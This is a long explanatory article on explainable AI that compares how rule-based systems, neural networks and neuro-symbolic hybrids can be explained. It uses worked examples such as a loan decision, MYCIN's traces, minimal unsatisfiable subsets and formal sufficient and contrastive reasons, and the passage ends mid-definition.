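# Explaining symbolic and neural AI under one framework, and what hybrid systems add

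## What are symbolic, sub-symbolic and hybrid systems, and what is it to explain one?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with their decisions. It goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied hand-written rules and could list the rules behind each answer. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) reports that interest faded after the mid-1980s and came back with the success of machine learning. XAI also has a legal side, since European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

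How a system works determines what such information can consist of. A symbolic system applies explicit rules to discrete symbols with stated meanings. A sub-symbolic system, today usually a neural network, computes with learned numbers that individually have no stated meaning. A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system combines a neural network with explicit symbolic knowledge or reasoning.

### One loan application, three systems

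Suppose someone applies for a loan who earns 2,000 a month, pays 900 a month on existing debts and has missed no payments in the past year. The bank could decide with a rule list:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. If debt repayments exceed 40% of income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Rule 1 does not apply, but rule 2 does because 900 is 45% of 2,000, so the answer is a refusal. The record of the facts and rules used to reach the answer is called a trace, and here it fits on one line.

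A small neural network could do the same job. Say it has three inputs (income and repayments, both in thousands, and the number of missed payments) and two intermediate units. Unit A computes 1.5 × income − 2 × repayments − missed payments. Unit B computes 3 × repayments − income + missed payments. Each unit replaces a negative result with zero. The output is A − 2B, and the bank refuses when the output is below zero. For this applicant, A is 1.2, B is 0.7, and the output is −0.2, so the bank again refuses.

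Every step of that arithmetic is visible, but it is hard to interpret because nobody chose the 1.5 or the 3 to stand for anything. A training procedure adjusted them until the outputs matched past decisions. With two units, a patient reader might still invent an interpretation of unit B, such as "something like debt pressure". That approach fails in large networks, which have millions or even trillions of such numbers.

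The hybrid design starts from a scan of the paper form. A network turns the image into facts, such as "monthly repayments: 900", and passes them to the three rules. Because the reading is uncertain, many hybrids pass on probabilities. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, complain that the field has no generally accepted formal definition, and propose one that fits more than two dozen existing systems. Their model consists of a logic and a belief function, and inference means computing

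F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

where φ is a formula, ω is one complete assignment of values to the symbols, l is the value the logic gives φ under that assignment, b is the weight that the network's outputs put on it, and m fixes how to add the assignments up. With finitely many assignments the integral is just a sum. Suppose the network gives probability 0.9 to "repayments exceed 40% of income" and, because of a smudge on the form, 0.2 to "missed a payment". If the two are independent, then "both" gets 0.18, "only high repayments" 0.72, "only a missed payment" 0.02 and "neither" 0.08. The rules refuse in every case except "neither", so the probability of refusal is 0.92.

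That is a fairly strict definition of the term. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it more loosely, as a family of methods that combine symbolic and neural techniques to learn from data and reason logically. The architectures that fit this looser definition vary widely in how separate they keep the rules from the network.

If the network misreads the 900 as a 400, the ratio drops to 20% and the rules approve the loan, yet every step of the trace is still correct. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such explanations are faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but do not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

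### Where "sub-symbolic" comes from, and why the line is blurred

The term "sub-symbolic" goes back at least to *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988), an article about models of human thought. In the traditional models, a symbol referred to something in the world, and a program manipulated it as a whole. Smolensky proposed that the units of a neural network correspond to finer constituents of symbols, which he named "subsymbols". Many subsymbols together represent what one symbol would, and they take part in numerical computation instead of symbol manipulation.

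Numbers are symbols too, in an ordinary sense, so a definition has to exclude them on some other ground. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2025) requires a symbolic representation to have a set of symbols, grammatical rules for combining them in possibly infinite ways, and a meaning for every symbol and every permitted combination. An array of numbers usually fails the combination requirement because its size is fixed at design time. It also fails the meaning requirement when the representation is distributed, where a single number means almost nothing without its neighbours. This can vary within one system. In the bank's network, the inputs meet the meaning requirement, since the first number is income whatever the others are, but units A and B do not.

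The distinction between symbolic and sub-symbolic systems is not sharp. A neural network can compute a logical function exactly. For example, a single unit can take two inputs, "missed a payment" and "repayments above 40%", each 1 or 0, add them, and output "refuse" when the total is at least 1. This unit is equivalent to rules 1 and 2 joined by "or". *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Zhang and Sheng, 2024) describes whole systems that use this idea, called logical neural networks, in which each neuron corresponds to an element of a formula and carries an upper and a lower bound on that element's truth.

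A program can also learn rules from data. A decision-tree algorithm repeatedly splits past applicants into groups, looking for the splits that leave the least error. Each path from the root of the finished tree to a leaf reads as an if-then rule that nobody wrote by hand. These rules may not be readable, because trees grow with the complexity of the data. As Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) write in *Symbols and Neurons*, "symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability". Interpretability also depends on the tree's size, the names of its conditions and its layout.

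The best criterion for telling symbolic from sub-symbolic systems seems to be whether their individual building blocks carry meaning, as Platzer (2024) suggests in *Intersymbolic AI*. They do in a formula and mostly do not in a network. By this criterion, the distinction is a matter of degree and depends on which part of a system one looks at. Neither "hand-written versus learned" nor "logic versus numbers" draws the line well, and Platzer also rejects the contrast between rule-based and learning-based AI. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, go further and hypothesize that symbols are communication tools, and that inside a mind they describe and guide the sub-symbolic processes that do the actual thinking. If that is right, a symbolic and a sub-symbolic account can both be true of one system, at different levels of description.

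### Four things people call an explanation

Confalonieri and colleagues find no clear agreement on what an explanation is. At least some of the disagreement arises because people use the word for four different things. The refused applicant can again serve as an example.

Someone may want to know which inputs mattered. Income and repayments did, but the clean payment record did not. They can find this out by running the system on altered applications, without looking inside it.

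Someone else may want to know how the system computed the answer. For the rule list, the explanation is the trace. For the network, it is the arithmetic through units A and B, or a shorter account that accurately describes that arithmetic. Testing altered applications alone cannot show how the answer was computed, because two systems can give the same output for every input but compute it differently.

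A justification is different again. Platzer gives the example that if it rains the road is wet, the road is not wet, and therefore it is not raining. A proof justifies that conclusion whatever machine produced it. The proof does not establish that the road is dry, which may require an image classifier. Similarly, the bank's trace justifies the refusal given the three rules and the facts on the form, but it does not show whether 40% is a sensible limit. The justification for an output can also be completely unrelated to how the system computed it. Platzer imagines a network whose training photographs of rain were all taken at night. It may label a rainy night scene correctly, and there may be good grounds for the label, even though the network is responding to darkness.

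In the fourth sense, explaining a system means telling a particular person what they need to know. The applicant probably wants to know what to change, while an auditor is checking the policy and an engineer suspects a bug in the scanner. Confalonieri and colleagues take three findings from Tim Miller's 2019 survey of philosophy and psychology: people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, they want one or two causes rather than the complete list, and they explain things in conversation, fitting the account to what the listener already believes. A lay user may even prefer a less accurate explanation that is easier to follow, so this sense conflicts somewhat with the other three.

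### Built-in, post-hoc and faithful

A built-in explanation, such as the trace, comes from the system's own operation, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an already trained system. Stan and colleagues treat these as the two main routes to explainability. An explanation of either kind is faithful when it correctly describes what the system computed, whether or not anyone finds it easy to understand. For example, a trace of forty thousand steps is built-in and faithful but too long to help the applicant.

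Post-hoc explanations can imitate a network accurately and still be unfaithful. A common approach trains a readable model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network, then measures fidelity, which is how accurately the tree reproduces the network's outputs. High fidelity is evidence about outputs, but the tree could match the network on every applicant in the test file and still compute its answers differently.

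The usual post-hoc method is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. Its best-known version is SHAP, published by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a reference applicant, switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values, and measures how much each switch changes the output. The change depends on the order of switching, so SHAP averages over all orders. For the bank's network, suppose the reference applicant earns 3,000, repays 600 and has no missed payments, which gives an output of 3.3. Switching income lowers the output by 1.5 if done first and by 2.9 if done after repayments, so income gets −2.2. Switching repayments lowers it by 0.6 if done first and by 2.0 if done after income, so repayments get −1.3. Missed payments are the same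 for both applicants and get 0. The shares add up to −3.5, the difference between the reference output of 3.3 and the real applicant's −0.2. In practice, the reference is usually an average over many people, and software often has to estimate the values because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. The result accurately describes inputs and outputs relative to the chosen reference, though another reference would give different numbers, and it does not describe units A and B inside the network.

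### Two open questions

Can one definition of explanation serve both rule lists and neural networks? And does joining the two make the result easier to explain?

The best short argument for a common definition is that a rule list and a network are both functions from inputs to outputs, so a definition stated over the function need not mention what is inside. One candidate is the sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values, when held fixed, guarantee the output. If income is held at 2,000 and repayments at 900, both of the bank's systems refuse whatever the number of missed payments. If either value is allowed to vary, approval becomes possible in both. The two values together are therefore a sufficient reason for refusal in both systems. A second candidate, causal abstraction, covers the inside of a system. It uses a simpler model, possibly a set of rules, to predict the effects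 of interventions on a more detailed one.

But the reason the two systems share omits a lot. With the same income and no missed payments, the rule list approves once repayments fall to 800, while the network already approves at 875. An applicant who knew only the shared reason would not know which figure to aim for, and an engineer would learn nothing from it about how either system works. Smolensky held that explanations of network behaviour resemble those of the physical sciences and are unlike the ones symbolic models provide. Confalonieri and colleagues observe that the explanations a system can give depend mainly on the kind of reasoning it uses. A definition of explanation loose enough to cover both kinds of system may therefore leave out what made the trace useful.

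Marra and colleagues are optimistic about hybrids. They write that such models can typically count as interpretable by design when the symbolic reasoning is of bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in both components. A user can see which symbols led to a prediction and how, and can correct a wrong one. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) proposes explaining these systems hierarchically, so that only the network outputs that matter to the reasoning need explaining. For example, if the refusal follows from income and repayments, there is no need to explain how the network read the smudged box.

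The same paper acknowledges, however, that the interaction between the neural and symbolic parts obscures what a hybrid does. Zhang and Sheng report the least favourable count. They graded 191 neuro-symbolic studies on whether the decision process and the representation linking network to logic are readable, and put 74 in the lowest grade, 110 in the next, and only 7 above that. They were judging designs, and their standard was strict. One system with explicit rules got the lowest grade because it uses a network to map images to the concepts in those rules. By that standard the bank's hybrid might also do badly, even though its trace answers many of the applicant's questions.

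Only tests with people could show how useful the trace is to an applicant. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning, 123 of them on hybrids, and found few such tests.

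## Are logic-based systems already explained by their proofs?

Researchers often treat rule-based systems as explained from the outset. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) defines an explainable model as one that can provide explanations without extra computation. It argues that rule-based systems and decision trees meet this definition, while deep neural networks do not unless someone adds an explanation module. This is about right for a small reasoner, but it is harder to defend once a user asks about something the system did not conclude, or why a rule is there.

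### From four rules to a trace

Suppose a heating company has a program that diagnoses faults with four rules:

1. If the boiler is running and the radiators are cold, the water is not circulating.
2. If the water is not circulating and the pump is silent, the pump has failed.
3. If the water is not circulating and the pump is humming, a valve is stuck.
4. If the pump has failed, send an engineer.

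A customer reports that the boiler is running, the radiators are cold and the pump is silent. The program puts these facts on a list, applies any rule whose conditions are all on the list, adds the rule's conclusion, and repeats until nothing new appears. The trace has three steps:

- Boiler running, radiators cold: the water is not circulating (rule 1).
- Water not circulating, pump silent: the pump has failed (rule 2).
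- Pump failed: send an engineer (rule 4).

Reading the trace backwards answers the question "why send an engineer?" An engineer is needed because the pump has failed. That conclusion follows from the silent pump and the lack of circulation, and the lack of circulation follows from the running boiler and the cold radiators. The explanation ends at what the customer reported.

"Why not a stuck valve?" is harder to answer because the trace contains nothing about valves. The program has to search its rules for any that could have concluded "a valve is stuck", which gives only rule 3, and then find the condition that failed. Rule 3 needs a humming pump, and nobody reported one. This answer also depends on treating anything missing from the list as false. If the customer had never listened to the pump, the program would have rejected the valve in the same way.

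### What MYCIN could answer

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, could answer both kinds of question. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of its builders, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the researchers agreed that showing doctors the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's questions. According to *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, the translation was manageable because rule authors had only 60 basic functions to work with, each with its own English template.

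MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could identify it. Any unsettled condition in those rules became a new goal, which it tried to settle by applying further rules or asking the doctor. It recorded every goal, the rules tried for it and the reason for each failure in a "history tree".

In one consultation MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN listed the organism's gram stain, rod shape and tolerance of oxygen, which it had already established, and displayed rule 37. Under that rule, an infection caught outside hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae family. A second WHY moved the explanation up to the next goal, identifying the organism, to which its family was relevant. HOW moved the explanation down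 to the basis for an earlier conclusion. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

The doctor could also ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN found the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, rule 33, and reported that the rule required a round organism, whereas this one was definitely rod-shaped. The history tree also covered rules that MYCIN had skipped to avoid circular reasoning. When asked why it had not used rule 112, MYCIN displayed a chain of goals that began and ended with the organism's identity.

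### What the traces left out

William Clancey, who had worked on these explanations, later tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules through a tutoring program called GUIDON. Students learned surprisingly little from the explanations. The best-known example from Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason and could apply the rule correctly without it, so a doctor who asked for the reason could only get the rule back.

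The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was just the order in which they had been entered. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the reason was that rule 535 comes before rule 543. Within a rule, the order of conditions sometimes had a medical reason that MYCIN could not express. For example, one rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics.

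William Swartout found a similar gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. The program could answer some questions, such as how it calculated a dose, but when one user asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he points out that a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. The program's account of its calcium check stated that a level above 10 sets a reduction factor to 0.75, but did not mention that high calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm. The traces also included bookkeeping steps more likely to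 confuse a doctor than to help.

Swartout solved this by recording the reasons while the program was being written. His system, XPLAIN, wrote the digitalis program from a set of medical facts and a set of general principles. One fact was that raised calcium and too much digitalis can each lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. One principle was to give less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that worsens its harmful effects. XPLAIN recorded how it broke each goal into smaller ones and used that record to justify the program's steps.

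MYCIN did use the rules it displayed, and neither critic showed that the traces were unfaithful. But the traces did not justify those rules, just as the bank's trace cannot show whether 40% is a sensible limit. XPLAIN supplied more of the justification, but its own medical facts still had to be supplied from outside. Clancey observed that a causal explanation can always go a level deeper, and that explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds.

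Clancey considered whether MYCIN's rules should have included the causes behind them and was doubtful, because a doctor often cannot confirm the intermediate steps of an infection directly and has to assume them. Many physicians also could not say why the rules they followed were correct. Looking back in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) went further and described "glass box" transparency as a relation between a design and the practices of a community. If he is right, the same rule can be transparent to an infectious-disease specialist and opaque to a student, and no change to the trace format will make it transparent to everyone.

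### Explaining a contradiction

Many symbolic systems do not work through a list of rules at all. A constraint solver takes a set of conditions and searches for a solution that satisfies all of them. When there is none, the user wants to know which conditions are responsible. Take a staff rota with four constraints:

1. Anna must work Monday or Tuesday.
2. Anna cannot work Monday.
3. Anna cannot work Tuesday.
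4. Ben works Wednesday.

No rota satisfies all four constraints. The first three already contradict one another, and removing any one of them ends the contradiction, so they form a minimal unsatisfiable subset. This subset is the explanation, and it leaves out Ben's Wednesday shift because that constraint plays no part in the contradiction.

A simple way to find such a subset is to remove each constraint in turn and run the solver on the rest. Without constraint 1, Anna can stay at home, so the procedure keeps that constraint. Without constraint 2 she can work Monday, and without constraint 3 she can work Tuesday, so it keeps these too. Without constraint 4 the contradiction remains, so it discards constraint 4.

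A set of constraints can have several minimal unsatisfiable subsets, and they can differ in size. Suppose the manager adds that Anna is on leave all week. This alone contradicts constraint 1, so the two form a second minimal unsatisfiable subset. A manager who saw only the original three constraints might let Anna work Monday and find that there was still no possible rota. A repair has to drop or relax at least one constraint in every minimal unsatisfiable subset, and dropping constraint 1 is enough here because it belongs to both.

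Such subsets can also explain ordinary conclusions. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) describes how to turn "why is this true?" into "why is there no solution in which it is false?" For the heating program, one adds the condition "do not send an engineer" and looks for the statements that together produce a contradiction. These are the added condition, the customer's three reports, and rules 1, 2 and 4. Rule 3 is not needed, so the remaining reports and rules match the trace.

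The explanation does not always match the computation this closely. A minimal unsatisfiable subset shows which constraints are enough to cause the contradiction, but a separate procedure usually has to find it after the solver has finished. The subset is therefore a post-hoc explanation of a symbolic system. It is correct about the constraints but does not describe the search, and the solver may have reached "no solution" in a different way.

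A trace describes the run but may not identify what mattered in it. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, show this for finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and move between a fixed number of states. One of their automata accepts the word "bbbbb". Its trace reaches an accepting state after two letters, which suggests that the first two b's are the reason. But the third b alone is enough, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a b in third place. They also prove that some languages need automata with at least 2ⁿ states, for a parameter n, even though a few letters are always enough to explain a decision. These short explanations are called sufficient reasons, and finding them takes extra computation, which rule-based systems were not supposed to need.

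### Programs that guess, and ontologies

Answer set programming (ASP) is a kind of logic programming in which a program can have several solutions, called answer sets, or none. Eiter and colleagues illustrate this with a small program about donkeys. Under one rule, old donkeys are sold if they are not musicians. Under the other, any donkey that stays unsold is a musician. Given one donkey aged 25, the program has two answer sets, one in which the donkey is sold and one in which it is a musician.

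To explain why the donkey is sold in the first answer set, a tool called xASP2 draws a graph that leads from "sold" to the facts that it is a donkey and is 25 years old, and to the assumption that it is not a musician. Another tool, xclingo, shows only the positive facts and leaves out the assumption. It lets programmers attach plain-language messages to rules, which should help users who do not know ASP. However, it can explain only what is in the answer set, so it cannot explain why something is absent from it. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018) reviews several older methods. Some produce graphs of this kind, and another writes the explanation as a logical formula.

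No explanation format removes the circularity in the assumption. The donkey is sold because it is not a musician, and it is not a musician because it is sold. The solver chose this answer by guessing. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008) labels guessed items as assumptions because nobody can construct a meaningful explanation for them. Eiter and colleagues similarly write that when a rule explicitly leaves a choice open, there is no better explanation than the choice. A fully symbolic system can therefore give an answer when there is no reason to prefer it to the alternative.

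Ontologies raise a different difficulty. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, often written in a description logic, from which a reasoner can derive which individuals belong to which classes. Suppose a hospital's ontology defines a clinician as an employee who treats patients. It lists Mara and Omar as employees, but only Mara as someone who treats patients. It follows that Mara is a clinician, and the usual explanation is a minimal set of statements that implies this.

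But someone may ask why Mara is a clinician and Omar is not. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) argues against giving two separate explanations, because the reader then has to compare them and they may have no features in common. It proposes contrastive explanations that line up what the two cases share, and it defines which of these to prefer. Here, both are employees, but only Mara is known to treat patients. Description logics do not normally treat missing information as false, so the reasoner has shown only that it cannot derive that Omar is a clinician, not that he isn't one.

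### A proof too long to read

All of these explanations would fit on a page, but in 2016 a solver produced a proof too large to store on any ordinary computer. It concerned Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for settling whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

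Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. They gave each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue, and required every triple to contain at least one red number and at least one blue number. One program split the problem into a million cases, and another showed that none of them had a solution. The work took about 35,000 processor hours, or roughly two days on 800 cores.

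A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in about a second. To show that no colouring exists for 7,825, the solver had to produce a proof, which came to almost 200 terabytes. Each line adds or removes a condition on the colours, and the last line is a contradiction. Heule and colleagues write that, to a human, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information", although in principle the proof is an excellent trace, since it is built in and every symbol has a stated meaning.

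This seems to show that a solver with clear symbols can be as opaque as any neural network, if "opaque" means that no person can follow how the system reached its answer. One could reply that a proof of any length can still be checked, queried and compressed.

The case that proofs already explain logic-based systems is strongest for checking. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second verification of the result, using a checker that had itself been formally proved correct. The reconstructed proof took up 175 terabytes, or 389 in a more detailed format, and checking the million cases took 2,608 days of processor time but never more than 67 megabytes of memory. The guarantee holds only if the conditions given to the solver correctly represent the problem. The program that Heule and colleagues used to write those conditions is 19 lines long, so a person can read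 it and use the checker to verify the rest. The bank's network has no comparable check. Rerunning its arithmetic confirms that the output is −0.2 but does not establish whether the applicant should be refused.

Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because the conditions define the problem and need no further justification. A checker for MYCIN could have confirmed every step of a consultation without answering Clancey's question about tetracycline.

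Querying the proof can give a partial explanation. Heule and colleagues briefly explain why the colouring fails at exactly 7,825. The two colours are interchangeable, so one can fix 2,520 as red. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are then red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. Each of these pairs forms a triple with 7,825, which therefore can be neither red nor blue. A reader can check both triples with a calculator, but has to return to the computation to find out why 5,180 must be red.

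Compression made the proof much easier to store but hardly easier to read. Heule and colleagues reduced it to 14 terabytes by combining techniques designed for compressing such proofs with general-purpose tools. They then published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how to split the cases. A solver can use the certificate to regenerate the whole proof in about 13,000 processor hours, and checking the proof takes another 16,000.

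A more promising kind of compression would shorten the list of triples. If a number occurs in only one triple, it can be coloured last, so that triple cannot cause a contradiction. Heule and colleagues removed such triples repeatedly, which cut the total from 9,472 to 7,336. The remaining triples must contain a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which could be much smaller. But unless it were very small, it would not explain much. The three constraints on Anna's shifts work as an explanation because a reader can see at once that they conflict, which nobody could see in a list of several thousand triples. Heule and colleagues ask whether the theorem has a proof that people can read, or whether the gigantic case distinction is the best there is.

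## Can one logical definition of a reason cover rules and neural networks alike?

The automaton that accepted "bbbbb" would have accepted any five-letter word with a b in third place, whatever states it passed through. Claims like this concern only inputs and outputs, so they can apply to any system that maps one to the other, including a neural network. Researchers in formal explainable AI, who use automated solvers to compute explanations with mathematical guarantees, have built a theory on such claims.

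### Two kinds of reason

Suppose a letting agency accepts tenants who have a steady income (x1) and also a guarantor (x2) or savings (x3). Each feature is 1 or 0, and the rule is f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3). An applicant with all three, written (1,1,1), is accepted, so f = 1.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use two kinds of reason for such an output in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. Let x be the applicant, S a set of features, R the remaining features and z any possible applicant.

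- S is a sufficient reason if f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for every z. The features in S keep the applicant's values, the rest can take any values, and the output stays the same.
- S is a contrastive reason if f(z_S, x_R) ≠ f(x) for some z. Only the features in S change, and at least one such change alters the output.

The useful reasons are the minimal ones, which stop being reasons if they lose any feature. For (1,1,1), income and guarantor form a minimal sufficient reason, {1,2}, and so do income and savings, {1,3}. Income alone is not enough, because the agency refuses people who have neither a guarantor nor savings. The minimal contrastive reasons are {1} and {2,3}, since the agency would refuse the applicant without the income, or without both the guarantor and the savings.

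Much of the literature calls minimal sufficient reasons "abductive explanations". Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, point out that in propositional logic they are prime implicants, which are conjunctions of facts that imply a formula but no longer imply it if any fact is removed. Here, the prime implicants are "x1 and x2" and "x1 and x3".

The two kinds of reason determine each other. One set hits another if they share at least one member. The sufficient reasons, {1,2} and {1,3}, are the minimal sets that hit both contrastive reasons, {1} and {2,3}. The contrastive reasons are likewise the minimal sets that hit both sufficient reasons.

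This holds for any function. If a set of features S is sufficient, no change outside S can alter the output, so no contrastive reason lies wholly outside S. S therefore hits every contrastive reason, meaning it shares at least one feature with each. If S is not sufficient, some change outside S alters the output, so the features outside S include a contrastive reason that S misses. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the sets that hit every contrastive reason, and the minimal ones are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument with the two kinds of reason exchanged shows that the minimal contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

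*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s. The staff rota had the same structure, since a repair had to drop a constraint from every minimal unsatisfiable subset. Because of the duality, a feature that appears in no minimal sufficient reason also appears in no minimal contrastive reason, and vice versa. An auditor who wants to know whether an applicant's nationality could have mattered can therefore check whichever list is easier to compute.

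Changing the features in a contrastive reason does not always change the output. In the bank's rule list, repayments alone form a contrastive reason for the refusal, but cutting them from 900 to 850 leaves the refusal in place, because 850 is still more than 40% of 2,000. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, strengthen the idea so that the change guarantees a new output. Suppose the agency refuses a tenant with a steady income but no guarantor or savings, (1,0,0). Adding a guarantor gives (1,1,0), which the agency accepts, with the sufficient reason {1,2}. The advice is then to find a guarantor and keep the income, and it works whether or not the tenant also saves.

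### A formula, a neuron and a tree

A single artificial neuron can compute the agency's rule. It multiplies the three features by 2, 1 and 1, adds the results and subtracts 2. This gives 2 for (1,1,1), 1 for (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), and zero or less for the other five possible applicants. A ReLU unit replaces negative results with zero, as units A and B did in the bank's network, so its output is positive for exactly the applicants whom the formula accepts. If a positive output means acceptance, the neuron and the formula have the same sufficient and contrastive reasons for every applicant, and finding those reasons doesn't require interpreting the weight of 2.

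The match depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. If savings could be −1 for someone in debt, an applicant with an income and a guarantor could score 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0 and fail, so {1,2} would no longer be sufficient. The range of possible inputs is therefore part of the definition.

Now suppose the agency uses a decision tree that first checks for a guarantor. If there is one, the tree checks income next. If not, it checks savings, and then income if there are any savings. For the applicant (1,0,1) the trace reads "no guarantor, has savings, steady income: accept". Income and savings guarantee acceptance with or without a guarantor, and {1,3} is the only minimal sufficient reason. The trace is faithful, because the tree did check for a guarantor, but an applicant reading it could reasonably conclude that having one would have hurt. As with the automaton, an explanation computed afterwards shows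 more clearly than the trace which facts secured the result.

### Finding a reason by deletion

The usual algorithm is the same one that found the contradiction in the staff rota, but applied to features instead of constraints. For (1,1,1), it starts with all three features fixed at their values.

1. Free the income. A solver finds (0,1,1), a refusal, so hold the income again.
2. Free the guarantor. With income and savings held, the agency accepts everyone who remains, so leave the guarantor free.
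3. Free the savings as well. The solver finds (1,0,0), a refusal, so hold the savings again.

The result is {1,3}, but trying savings before the guarantor would have given {1,2}. The algorithm needs only one pass because freeing more features can only make the output easier to change, so any feature it had to keep earlier would still be needed later.

With n features, this takes n solver calls. Testing every feature separately and then freeing all those that pass doesn't work as a shortcut, because under the agency's rule either the guarantor or the savings can be freed, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about networks. It adds that the order of testing strongly affects the size of the result, and that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

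Models differ mainly in how hard each call is. A call is easy in a decision tree because every way to be refused is a path in the tree. The agency's tree has three refusing leaves. To reach one of them, the applicant (1,1,1) would have to lose the income, both the guarantor and the savings, or both the guarantor and the income. A set of features is sufficient if it contains at least one feature from each of these combinations, and we can check this by reading down the list. The smallest contrastive reason is the shortest combination on the list.

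The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find. It is the smallest set that hits everything on the list, and finding smallest hitting sets is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known algorithm explodes in the worst cases. A network has no list of leaves, and even checking one set can require a search through combinations of active and inactive units. Bassan and colleagues credit the main results on smallest reasons to Pablo Barceló and co-authors, who published them in 2020.

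| Model | One minimal sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | One call per feature, each NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that, as far as anyone knows, would stay hard even with a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly.

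Explanations can be hard to compute even for symbolic models, so the table shouldn't be read as a simple contrast between easy symbolic models and hard networks. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) analyses decision trees, decision sets and decision lists, all of which people can inspect directly. Decision sets are plain collections of if-then rules, yet some explanations are harder to compute for them than for trees. Many of the hardness proofs rest on the problem of deciding whether a model ever changes its answer. In a tree, one can check this by looking at the leaves. It is harder to check with overlapping rules, because together they may cover every possible case without any single rule showing it. The definition therefore applies to both kinds of system, but the difficulty of computing explanations depends on how a model organises its rules as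 well as on whether it has any.

### Impossible inputs and probable reasons

The condition "for every z" can make a reason longer than necessary, even when the reason is easy to compute. Suppose the agency's website turns away anyone with neither a guarantor nor savings. The input (1,0,0) then never reaches the rule, and a steady income guarantees acceptance by itself. The strict definition still counts (1,0,0), so a reason must include a second feature to exclude that input.

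The standard reply is to include the restriction in the definition. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, allow a constraint on which inputs to consider when searching for changes of output. Ignatiev and colleagues list further work on such constraints, including constraints extracted from data. With the website's restriction added, {1} becomes both the only minimal sufficient reason and the only minimal contrastive reason for (1,1,1), so the duality still holds. This answers the objection for forms and databases, where somebody can write the constraints down. It helps much less with photographs, because nobody has a formula that separates possible photographs from noise.

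Another reply is to give up certainty. Bassan and colleagues define a local δ-sufficient reason as a set S for which

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

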